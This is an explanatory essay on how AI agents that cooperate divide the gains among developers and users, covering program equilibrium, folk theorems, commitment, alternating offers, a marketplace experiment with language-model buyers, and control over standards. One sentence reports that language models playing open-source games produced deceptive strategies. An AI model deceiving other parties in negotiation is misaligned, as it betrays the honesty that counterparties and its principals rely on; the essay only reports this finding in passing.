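# Who gains when AI agents cooperate: how the choice of a cooperation scheme divides the surplus among developers and users

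## Programs that read each other and the gains they can share

AI agents are software systems that buy, sell, schedule and negotiate for people and firms with little supervision. Agents that serve different parties can often achieve more by working together, and there is usually more than one way to do so. For instance, the agents of two delivery firms might pool their vans under either firm's timetable. Both plans save fuel, but each saves more for the firm whose timetable it follows. Such a plan is a *cooperation scheme*, which fixes what each agent does and therefore what each party gets. How cooperation schemes divide the gains is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

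*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of advanced AI agents were still fairly rare in early 2025, though some already traded million-dollar assets. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A dispute over how to divide gains counts as conflict in this sense, even when every party would prefer some deal to none.

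### Payoffs, equilibrium and efficiency

Two programmers share a computer, and each must decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. The example comes from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Each gets 3 if both open their space and 1 if both keep it closed. If only one opens, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. These illustrative numbers are *payoffs*, which measure how good a result is for a player and need not be money.

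Each programmer gets more by closing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other opens, 1 rather than 0 if the other closes). So both close and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had opened. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, with opening as "cooperate" and closing as "defect". In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither can retaliate later.

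Mutual closing is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, describes an equilibrium as a self-enforcing contract, because each party wants to keep its part as long as it expects the others to keep theirs. An outcome is *efficient* if nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Mutual closing is an equilibrium but is inefficient, since both programmers would gain if both opened. Mutual opening is efficient. The lopsided result in which one opens and the other closes is also efficient, because any change would leave the player who gets 4 worse off. An efficient outcome therefore need not be fair. All the efficient outcomes of a game together form its *Pareto frontier*.

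If the programmers reach no arrangement, each keeps the space closed and gets 1. That pair of payoffs, (1, 1), is the *disagreement point*. The *surplus* is what the parties gain above it by cooperating, here 2 each. A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. The harshest thing one programmer can do is close, and the other's best reply is to close too, so the minimax value is also 1. The two values can differ in other games, because what players get without a deal isn't always the worst they can do to each other.

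### Handing in a program instead of a move

The dilemma changes when players submit programs instead of moves. In a *program game*, each program can read the text of the others before picking an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a list of instructions and a file, which other programs can open and compare with their own text. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

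If both programmers submit the rule, each copy finds that the two texts match and opens the disk space, and each programmer gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, whether a program that always defects or a clever imitation of the rule, the comparison fails, the remaining copy defects, and the programmer who switched gets 1 at best. Neither programmer gains by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. The players sustain cooperation in a single meeting, without a court, reputation or second round. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the rule, which later writers nicknamed CliqueBot, through four separate works, the oldest from 1984.

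The old equilibrium remains alongside the new one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any pair of moves in equilibrium in the original game stays in equilibrium when each player submits a program that makes its move whatever the other program does. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium. Readable code makes a better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Tennenholtz's "folk theorem" shows that a great many other outcomes can be equilibria too.

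CliqueBot also requires identical text. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, if someone in another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other even though both programmers wanted to cooperate. Researchers have designed more robust programs that respond to behaviour instead of text. Some search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, which may be impossible to find when the opponent is a large neural network. Others simulate the opponent and cooperate only if it cooperates in the simulation. To stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates with a small probability without running the simulation. These programs do not need identical text, but they still need a rule for what counts as cooperation when several kinds are possible.

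The model assumes that programs can fully inspect each other, which is a strong assumption for real agents. Duclaux and colleagues note that an outsider can often query a deployed model only as a black box, or knows little more than which model family it belongs to. In the extreme case where a program has no information about its opponent, the game reduces to the original one. However, Cooper and colleagues use "program" broadly, to include prompts that people write and language models interpret, and smart contracts, which are agreements that run as code. Language models can already play games of this type. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested leading models and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies among the programs.

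### Developers, users and the word "principal"

In the disk-space story, the programmer and the player were the same person, but with commercial AI agents they are usually separate. A *developer* is the organisation that builds an agent and chooses the cooperation protocol it follows. A *user* is the person or firm the agent acts for in a given dealing. When a traveller asks a travel company's booking agent to haggle over a room, the company is the developer and the traveller is the user. The hotel's agent has its own developer and user.

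Papers often use the term *principals* instead, meaning anyone whose interests an agent should serve. The term comes from economics. Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the principal-agent problem as the mismatch of interests that can arise when one party acts on behalf of another. The travel company and the traveller both have interests an agent should serve, so authors use the term for either. Clifton's principals are AI developers playing a game in which their moves are the agents they deploy. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), principals are the humans who delegate to machines, which is closer to "users".

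Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, classes both as "principals". It lists three types: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users of those products. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, though users have some entitlements that operators cannot override. When Claude negotiates, an agent acting for the other side is a "non-principal", and Claude should be honest and considerate towards that side without representing its interests.

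The word "developer" can be ambiguous. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a developer is a customer of OpenAI's programming interface, such as a shop that builds a service chatbot, and not the laboratory that trained the model. For the division of gains, the developer is whoever chooses how the agent cooperates, which could be the shop, or OpenAI if it trained the behaviour into the model. The *Model Spec* also warns that users' goals may not align with the developer's, and it gives developers' messages more authority than users'. A single payoff number for each side can therefore combine what the developer and the user each receive.

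Choosing an agent is itself a strategic move. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) analyse this choice in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, with "stakeholders" who both select an agent and collect what it earns. In one stylised example, two stakeholders bargain over a contract, and one can add a market-price tool that strengthens its bargaining position. When both use cheap models, the tool raises its owner's payoff from 3.85 to 3.90 but cuts the other side's from 4.62 to 3.90, reducing the total by 0.67. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, although both sides would be better off using costlier models without the tool, which would give the tool's owner 3.91 and the other side 4.23. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how competing for a larger share can shrink the total.

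### Three schemes, one choice

An even simpler game removes that waste and leaves only the division of the surplus. Agents A and B each choose one of three cooperation schemes, X, Y or Z. If their choices match, the scheme goes ahead; otherwise, neither gets anything.

| Choices | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Both choose Y | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Both choose Z | 2 | 5 | 7 |
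| Any mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching is self-enforcing here. Suppose both agents have settled on X, which gives B only 1. B would get 5 if both switched to Z, but if B switches alone, the schemes don't match and B gets 0. Either agent would also get 0 by switching alone from any of the three schemes, so all three are Nash equilibria, and the agents don't need to read each other's code to prevent cheating.

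This game can leave out cheating, the hard part of the prisoner's dilemma, because the identical-program rule already deals with it, at least where agents can read each other fully. The rule can be written in three versions, one for each scheme: cooperate by scheme X (or Y, or Z) if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise do not cooperate. Two developers choosing among these versions face exactly the payoffs in the table. Each version makes its own scheme safe from cheating, so the rule gives developers no reason to prefer one scheme to the others.

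Efficiency gives no reason to choose between the three outcomes either. All three are efficient, because every change of scheme helps one side and hurts the other. Moving from Z to Y adds 4 for A and takes 1 from B, and moving from Y to X adds another 4 for A and takes 3 from B. The disagreement point is (0, 0), so each side's whole payoff is surplus. If the payoffs are in a common unit such as money, A takes about 91 per cent of the surplus under X, 60 per cent under Y and 29 per cent under Z. X yields the largest total, but this gives B no reason to prefer it, because B receives only 1.

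The minimax values are a little above the disagreement point. B cannot hold A to 0 by always choosing Z, because A can then choose Z too and get 2. B can hold A's payoff lowest by choosing at random, with probability 3/23 for X, 5/23 for Y and 15/23 for Z. Whichever scheme A chooses, it then gets 30/23 on average, about 1.3. The same calculation for B gives 20/29, about 0.7. (If an agent could also refuse every scheme, it could hold the other to 0.) Even the side that does worst under a scheme gets more than its minimax value, since B gets 1 under X and A gets 2 under Z.

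Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a commercial case with the same structure. Two stakeholders must choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. One owns a powerful proprietary model and prefers free-form language. The other relies on a limited open-source model, pays more to process language, and prefers a structured format. If both use free-form language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, these payoffs are reversed. If the formats differ, each loses 2. There is also an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random but is more likely to pick the format it prefers. The formats then match slightly less than half the time, and the expected total drops from 8 to about 1.8.

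A shared random signal avoids those collisions. If both sides see the same coin toss and use free-form language on heads and the structured format on tails, they always match, and each gets 4 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because that would only cause mismatches. A and B can also mix schemes this way. An even chance of X or Y gives them (8, 2.5) on average, and an even chance of Y or Z gives (4, 4.5). An even chance of X or Z gives (6, 3), which is worse than using Y alone, since Y gives A the same amount and B more. With the right odds, the agents can reach any division on the frontier between the three schemes. Someone still has to set the odds, and A and B disagree about those too.

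This is a *bargaining problem*, a situation with several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. A ranks the schemes X, Y, Z, and B ranks them in reverse. If X becomes the standard instead of Z, A gets 8 more and B gets 4 less. Economists have devised rules, called bargaining solutions, that use the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point to pick one division, but the parties would first have to agree on a rule. All three schemes are cooperative and efficient, which leaves open who decides which one the agents use and who loses by it.

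## Why the theory leaves the split open

Identical programs can protect scheme X, Y or Z from cheating, but A and B rank the three schemes in opposite orders. Game theory does little to settle the choice, because Tennenholtz proved that very few divisions of the surplus are impossible to sustain. His result is called a *folk theorem*, after a similar result about repeated games that theorists knew long before anyone published it.

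### The folk theorem and its proof

A *payoff profile* lists each player's average payoff. It is *feasible* if some combination of strategies produces it, where a strategy is either a fixed move or a random choice among moves with set probabilities. In Tennenholtz's version, each player randomises independently. A profile is *individually rational* if every player gets at least its minimax value. According to the theorem, players can reach a payoff profile in program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational.

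To prove the "if" part for two players, pick any such profile and call the strategies that produce it the target. Both players submit the same text, which contains three instructions:

1. Compare the other player's program with this one.
2. If the texts differ, play the strategy that holds the other player to its minimax value.
3. If the texts match, play this player's part of the target.

The same text can produce different moves because it contains a part for each player, and each program runs the part for its own position. If both players submit the text, they play the target. If one submits anything else, the remaining copy detects the difference and holds the player who switched to at most its minimax value. The target already gave that player at least as much, so switching gains nothing. With more than two players, each program checks all the others, and the rest punish the player whose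 text differs.

The "only if" part has a short proof for two players. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player has a mix of moves that guarantees it at least its minimax value, whatever the other does. A player who expected less could submit a program that ignores the opponent and plays that mix. So no equilibrium can give either player less than its minimax value.

The identical-program rule for the disk-space game is a special case, with mutual opening as the target and closing as the punishment. The punishment never happens in equilibrium. The threat works because a player cannot rewrite its program after the other has switched, so it would carry out the punishment even if doing so lowered its own payoff. The target is a constant that the programmers set before submitting their programs, and the proof holds whether that target gives a large payoff to both players or to only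 one.

### The split inside the prisoner's dilemma

The disk-space game also contains a dispute over division, even though it seems to have only one cooperative outcome, in which both programmers open their space. Suppose, as in many textbook versions, that a programmer who closes while the other opens gets 5 instead of 4. The other payoffs stay at 3 each if both open, 1 each if both close, and 0 for a programmer who opens alone.

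Now suppose both players submit the same program, which compares the two submitted texts. If the texts match, player 1 closes with probability 0.6 and player 2 always opens. If they differ, the program closes. Player 1 then gets 4.2 on average (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3) and player 2 gets 1.2 (0.4 × 3). Player 2 can't gain by switching to another program alone, because the texts would then differ, player 1's disk would close, and player 2 would get at most 1.

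More generally, if player 1 closes with probability *q*, the payoffs are 3 + 2*q* for player 1 and 3 − 3*q* for player 2. Player 2 gets at least its minimax value of 1 as long as *q* is at most two thirds. At two thirds, the payoffs are about (4.33, 1), and player 1 takes the entire surplus. Reversing the roles gives (1, 4.33). Every division along the path from one of these points to the other through (3, 3) is efficient and is a program equilibrium. The total falls from 6 at (3, 3) to 5.33 at the ends, but the ends are still efficient because player 1 cannot get 4.33 while player 2 gets more than 1, and the same holds with the roles reversed.

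In the game with schemes X, Y and Z, the theorem excludes even less. Each side's worst payoff on the Pareto frontier (2 for A and 1 for B) is above its minimax value (about 1.30 and 0.69), so the theorem allows every point on the frontier, from (10, 1) through (6, 4) to (2, 5).

### What shared randomness adds

Player 1 could randomise alone in the prisoner's dilemma because player 2 always opened, but A and B need to coordinate their randomisation. If each tosses its own coin to choose between X and Y, they match only half the time and get (4, 1.25) on average, instead of the (8, 2.5) they get from a shared coin. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only separate randomisation, so it applies to the three schemes themselves but to none of the efficient mixtures between them.

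Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, closed this gap for two-player games. In one of their examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. To get 5 each on average, they need a shared lottery that picks which of them will fight. If they randomize separately, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8.

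The players in this model choose commitment devices instead of programs. A device could be a contract, a lawyer with a known temperament, or a shop's promise to match a competitor's price. Each device's move depends on which device the other player has chosen. It cannot depend on the other device's final move, because that could be circular. For example, if two shops each promised to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices would satisfy both promises. Players can also decline to commit and play the original game.

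Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any two-player game, a single set of such devices can support every division that is feasible with shared randomness and gives each player at least their minimax value. Contracts or lawyers therefore leave the split just as open as readable code does, and the freedom to opt out does not narrow the range of possible splits.

The players can toss the coin without a trusted third party. In a *jointly controlled lottery*, each side secretly picks heads or tails, and they use one scheme if the picks match and another if they don't. If at least one side picks at random with even odds, each scheme has an even chance whatever the other side does, so neither side can rig the result alone. Cooper and colleagues suggest a similar method for programs. Each player hides a random number in its own program, and the programs combine the numbers when they interact.

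However, shared randomness does not settle the split. In the fighting game, the lottery that makes (5, 5) possible also makes (8, 2), (2, 8), and every split in between possible.

### Programs that simulate each other

The proofs so far allow any program, including ones that depend on identical text. A narrower class might support fewer divisions of the surplus. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes one narrower class, programs that simulate their opponents. They work much like tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy of copying the other player's last move. The simulated opponent may itself be simulating, and so on, which creates an imaginary series of rounds inside a single meeting. Each program sees only the round just before its own.

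This short memory does exclude some divisions. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues analyse, one player receives $3 and can either keep it or send it to a second player, which doubles it to $6. The second player then returns either $2 or $4. If the second player returns each amount about half the time, both players average about $3. Oesterheld's programs cannot sustain an equilibrium in which the first player sends the money and the second randomises in this way, because a program that observes a single $2 return cannot distinguish the agreed mix from an attempt to cheat.

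Cooper and colleagues designed programs with a longer memory, which work in four steps:

1. The program reads down a list of random numbers until it finds one below a small threshold. The count of numbers before that point is its round.
2. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with the start of the list cut off, so that each simulated program finds itself in an earlier round.
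4. It looks at the whole simulated history and chooses its move.

A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation. If it cheats in one round, a program in a later round may detect this and punish it. The players can also replace a random mix with a fixed pattern across rounds, which makes any departure from it visible. In the trust game, these programs can sustain the roughly even split that the earlier ones could not.

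Cooper and colleagues proved that when all the programs read the same random list, their programs can reach every payoff profile that is feasible with shared randomness and gives each player strictly more than its minimax value. This holds for any number of players. The split is as open as it was when the programs needed identical text, apart from divisions that leave someone exactly at the minimax value. If the list comes from combined random numbers of limited length, there is a last possible round, and a program that could identify it might cheat there safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that long enough numbers would make this impractical.

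Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can reach fewer divisions, and an equal division may be among those lost. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who grabs alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two or more pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Each pirate's minimax value is at most 9, so the folk theorem allows 10 each. But Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs cannot sustain this equal division when each pirate has a separate source of randomness.

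The pirates draw their rounds independently, which makes cheating hard to deter. A pirate can cheat only in late rounds, and the others will notice only if their own rounds are later still. Hiring lawyers is an effective punishment only if two pirates do it at once, and two pirates who notice independently will often fail to do so. Grabbing in return does not deter pirate 1. When several pirates grab, the first two in numerical order get 14 each, so pirate 1 can average at least 10.5 by grabbing with probability three quarters, even if the other two always grab.

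The pirates' payoffs also allow a very uneven equilibrium that needs no simulation. If pirates 1 and 2 both grab, they get 14 each and pirate 3 gets nothing, whatever it does. Neither grabber gains by stopping. Restricting the programs therefore rules out the equal split but keeps a split that leaves one pirate with nothing.

The restriction has no such effect in some simpler games. When each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's move, Cooper and colleagues recover all the payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately, again provided they are strictly above the minimax values. The original disk-space game has this form, because opening lowers a programmer's own payoff by 1 and raises the other programmer's by 3, whatever the other does.

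Limiting the programs does not remove any of the three schemes in A and B's game either. Because matching is self-enforcing, programs that always play the chosen scheme are enough to sustain it, and Duclaux and colleagues proved that such equilibria remain equilibria however little information the programs have about each other. Only forbidding a scheme outright would remove it, and A and B would disagree about which one to forbid.

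### Equilibria in a small library

Real developers might choose from a short list of known programs instead of all possible ones. Duclaux and colleagues examined this case with eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma. Some always cooperate or always defect, and others test how the opponent behaves. One of them, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1.

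They found 21 extreme equilibria (the corner points of the full set of equilibria) in three separate groups. In one group, the players always cooperate and each gets 2, while in another they always defect and each gets 0. The third group is a single equilibrium in which both players choose at random among three programs. They both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average.

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population they started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did. This is encouraging evidence that competition can lead agents away from mutual defection, at least among these programs.

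It is much weaker evidence that competition leads to an equal split. Both players get the same payoff in all three groups, but the library has no program designed to produce anything else. Against a given opponent, each program either cooperates or defects with certainty, and the only such pair of moves that benefits both players is mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used here, adding the earlier program, in which player 1 defects with probability 0.6 and player 2 always cooperates, would create an equilibrium that gives player 1 a payoff of 2.6 and player 2 only 0.2.

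A library for A and B's game would have to include programs for X, Y and Z. An agent that abandoned any of these schemes alone would do worse, so a population that had settled on one would tend to stay there. The scheme it settled on could depend more on where it started than on the scheme's merits.

### Symmetry, efficiency and robustness

The folk theorem identifies which outcomes the players can sustain, but not which one they will choose. Perhaps a further principle, such as symmetry, singles out one division. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players are in identical positions, so (3, 3) looks like the obvious answer. One could build symmetry into the programs by hiding from them which player they are. Two identical programs would then have to use the same odds, and the best they could do would be for both to open.

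A and B are not in identical positions, however. They could get 4.4 each by using Y with probability 0.6 and Z with probability 0.4, but this treats one unit of A's payoff as equal to one unit of B's. If A recorded its payoffs in a currency worth half as much, its numbers would double while its circumstances stayed the same. Equal numbers would then require them to use Y with probability 1/9 and Z with probability 8/9, which is much worse for A.

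Equal treatment could also mean a coin flip between X and Z, the two sides' favourite schemes, although Y is at least as good for both sides as the coin flip. Fairness rules are attempts to choose among such interpretations, and they need assumptions that the folk theorem does not provide.

Efficiency is valuable because it rules out waste. *Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018), a preliminary draft, reports a proof that some commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, and contrasts this with the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues. Such a protocol could prevent a mismatch between A and B, but X, Y and Z are all efficient, so it would still have to select one of them or some mixture. Safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party at least as well off, also remove waste without specifying where on the frontier the parties should end up.

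A stricter standard would be to choose the largest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this gives (3, 3), the same answer as symmetry. In the other game it gives X, under which A gets 10 of the 11 units. The two principles give different answers when the cooperative schemes favour different sides.

Another option is to prefer robust divisions, where each player has a clear reason not to leave. At (4.33, 1) in the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 is indifferent between staying and facing the punishment, so a small error in estimating the payoffs could break the arrangement. If each player must get at least 0.5 more than its minimax value, the range shrinks to the divisions between (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). In A and B's game, the same requirement narrowly excludes X but allows a mixture of about 94 per cent X and 6 per cent Y. The requirement rules out only the extreme divisions, so most of the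 dispute remains.

Robustness to differences in code doesn't settle the split either. Suppose A and B both use simple programs that simulate the other program and copy its choice. When a program acts without simulating, it plays a default, which is X for A's program and Z for B's. The chain of simulations can end at either default, so each program plays X about half the time and Z about half the time, independently of the other. They match only about half the time, and the average payoffs are roughly 3 for A and 1.5 for B, compared with 6 and 4 under Y.

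B could avoid the mismatches by submitting a program that accepts any scheme A's program plays. If A then submitted a program that always played X, the two would cooperate every time, and B would get 1.

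## How early movers and standard-setters tilt the split

B's accept-anything program leaves the choice of scheme to A's developer. Under the same payoffs, B could have reversed the result by moving first and releasing a program that only plays Z. A would then get 2 by playing Z and 0 by playing anything else.

The argument that early movers gain starts from two features of this game: all three schemes are efficient, and a side that departs alone from the shared scheme gets nothing. Each side therefore does best to use the scheme it expects the other to use, even if it likes that scheme least. So a side that can set which scheme everyone expects can pick its favourite, and the other side will follow.

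The last step depends on whether anyone can fix expectations. A developer might do it by committing to a scheme, making the first proposal, or controlling which schemes a standard allows.

### Committing before the other side

In a 1956 essay that forms a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how a buyer can get a better price by giving up the freedom to pay more. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gets the lowest price the seller would take.

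Schelling adds that a bargainer can bind itself by sending an agent with instructions that are hard to change, provided the other side can see them. An AI agent with readable code can fit this description well. If A's developer irrevocably deploys an agent that only plays X, B's best reply is X and the split is (10, 1). If B's developer instead commits first to Z, the split is (2, 5). If both commit before learning what the other has done, the schemes don't match and both get 0. Schelling describes the same failure between two bargainers whose binding offers cross in the mail.

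Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, applies this reasoning to developers who must make their systems compatible. If one developer chooses first and the other can see the choice, the follower adapts, because it gains nothing from a mismatch. If they choose at the same time, their choices may or may not match. A close race resembles simultaneous choice, since each developer may lock in a design before it sees its rival's. In this simple model, coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead.

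A developer in a close race therefore has to weigh the chance that its rival has already committed. Suppose A and B will settle on Y if neither commits, and a developer that waits will follow any commitment its rival has made. By committing, A gains 4 if B has not committed (10 instead of 6) and loses 2 if B has (0 instead of 2). A should therefore commit if the chance that B has already committed is below two thirds. B would gain only 1 (5 instead of 4) and could lose 1, so it should commit only if the chance that A has already committed is below one half. A can accept a higher risk because it has more to gain from its favourite scheme.

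Being able to read another agent's code can be a handicap in bargaining. Schelling points out that a bargainer known to be unreachable has an advantage, because it can't be deterred from making a commitment by hearing that the other side has already made one. A developer might gain the same advantage if its agent visibly ignored other programs' code, but the agent would lose the protection against cheating that comes from reading it.

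### Making the first offer

Commitment is an extreme case, because the other side can only accept or refuse. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers model, two players divide one unit, and a player who refuses an offer can make a counter-offer one round later. A gain that arrives a round later keeps only a fraction *d* of its value. This fraction, the *discount factor*, is close to 1 for a patient player.

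The first proposer gets a share *x* of the surplus. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round and can expect *x* then, which is worth *dx* now. The first proposer therefore offers *dx* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). With *d* = 0.5 the first proposer gets about 0.67, and with *d* = 0.9 it gets about 0.53. As *d* approaches 1, the split approaches half each.

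The same method works for A and B if they can use a shared coin to choose randomly between schemes. Each offer gives the other side *d* times what it would get by refusing and making the next offer.

| How A and B settle | Payoffs if A goes first | Payoffs if B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | (10, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Alternating offers, *d* = 0.5 | (8.4, 2.2) | (4.2, 4.5) |
| Alternating offers, *d* = 0.9 | (6.5, 3.6) | (5.8, 4.0) |

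Going first is worth 8 to A under binding commitment but only about 0.6 when both sides are patient and can make counteroffers. Software can exchange offers in a fraction of a second, so very little value should be lost between rounds. The model therefore predicts only a small advantage for the agent that proposes first.

However, this prediction assumes that the responder considers what it could get by refusing, and experiments with language models suggest that many don't. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, invented data for two trades, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might ask for a particular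 dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals and pay for one. Its instructions were to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

The researchers found that when three identical businesses differed only in their position in the search results, the leading models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Assistants chose the first proposal in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The most balanced case was GPT-4.1 buying from contractors, where it chose the first 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

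Bansal and colleagues conclude that the assistants settled for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers, which would reward businesses more for fast replies than for good products. In Rubinstein's terms, such an agent behaves as if *d* were close to 0, and a seller who understood this could ask for nearly the whole surplus. The experiment didn't test that, because it measured only which business won the sale, not how far a fast seller could raise its price or how much better a later offer would have to be to win. The agents also didn't learn from earlier dealings, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

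### Controlling the menu

The rules of a negotiation determine who can propose first and what they can propose. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, part of an economics textbook, illustrates this with a mining company, Bunker, and the town of Kellogg. A worker becomes mayor and can now set the legal limit on emissions, so Bunker must either comply or leave. The mayor chooses low emissions and Bunker stays. The worker's payoff is 159 and Bunker's is 61, which CORE Econ notes is barely more than Bunker would get by closing down and mining elsewhere.

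In 1985, the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished relational power, the ability to affect what others do under the existing rules, from "meta-power", the ability to change the rules (quoted in Guzzini 1993, *Structural power*). In a market of AI agents, whoever decides which programs, messages and defaults a shared standard allows would hold meta-power.

Even a little control over which schemes are available can be valuable. If B chooses the scheme, it picks Z and A gets 2. If A can first strike one scheme from the standard, it strikes Z, B picks Y, and A gets 6. If instead A chooses and B strikes first, B strikes X and gets 4 instead of 1. A standard could also exclude a scheme without banning it, for instance if its message format could express X and Y but not Z.

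Defaults can have an even stronger effect. If a standard requires agents to use X unless they agree on something else, B can't get Y without A's consent, and A would lose 4 by consenting. Because X is efficient, no other scheme is better for both sides, so they have no alternative to agree on.

A menu also determines which issues the parties can combine. Schelling gives an example with two projects, each of which costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B (not the agents above). A single party must carry out each project, and neither party can pay the other. If they negotiate the projects separately, A will never do either, because it would spend 3 to gain 2. B does both and ends up with 2, while A gets 4 without doing any work. If B can link the projects and credibly threaten to abandon both unless A does one, A accepts and ends up with 1, while B gets 5. The total is 6 either way, so the agenda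 changes only the split. A protocol for agents would therefore favour B if it allowed packages and A if it required them to settle each task separately.

States have fought over standards in this way. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that disputes over international communications were mainly about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. Other scholars had focused on market failure, where states miss an outcome that would benefit them all and a well-designed institution can help. Good design helps less on the frontier, because one state's gain is another's loss. Krasner concluded that the relative power of states explained the results better than market failure did.

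Radio spectrum is one of Krasner's cases. Countries that use the same frequencies can interfere with each other, so they all benefit from agreeing on an allocation. Before the 1970s, according to Krasner, allocation caused little conflict because states mainly wanted to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone. New technologies then changed what states wanted and how much power they had, and they began to fight over the shares. *Economics of spectrum allocation*, an article from the period of these disputes, describes how a small group of high-technology nations had written the sharing rules to suit their own interests and built a massive telecommunications infrastructure on them. Developing countries were pressing for new rules, but the existing equipment already depended on the old ones.

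This supports the view that those who write a standard can secure a larger share. It is weaker evidence that moving early helps by itself, because the countries that arrived early were also the powerful ones. Krasner's other cases suggest that power can matter even without a standard. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from aircraft or satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very uneven. No international regime developed, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

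Keohane (2010) notes in *Stephen Krasner* that Krasner accepted his argument was logically consistent with the market-failure account, which Keohane had helped develop. Institutions can bring states to the frontier while power determines where on it they end up. A shared protocol could likewise benefit every developer and still give most of the gain to the one that wrote it.

### When the early mover loses its advantage

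Early movers keep their advantage only if they cannot easily change their minds. In a program game, a submitted program is final, but a commercial developer can usually release an update. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet. The buyer's commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reason to refuse.

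How large the obstacle to switching must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose A has deployed an X-only agent and B insists on Z. In a single dealing, A gets 0 if it stands firm, or 2 minus the cost of the update if it switches. A's threat to stand firm is therefore credible only if the update costs more than 2, or more than 20 if one update would cover ten dealings. When updates cost little and dealings are frequent, the threat fails against a rival willing to hold out. These conditions do less to help a rival that needs a deal at once.

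Once A has truly locked in X, B loses 1 in any dealing where it refuses to adapt. Refusing can still benefit B if more dealings follow, because each later one under Z instead of X brings it 4 more. Torges notes that repeated play encourages this kind of holding out, which can also delay agreement for everyone.

In a single interaction, refusal works if A learns of it before committing. B's developer could publish a program that accepts Y or Z but never X. A's best reply is then Y, and the split is (6, 4). If A's developer has published a program that accepts X or Y but never Z, both programs accept Y. They could cooperate if they also had a rule for finding the scheme that both accept, whereas an X-only program and a Z-only program would have no scheme in common.

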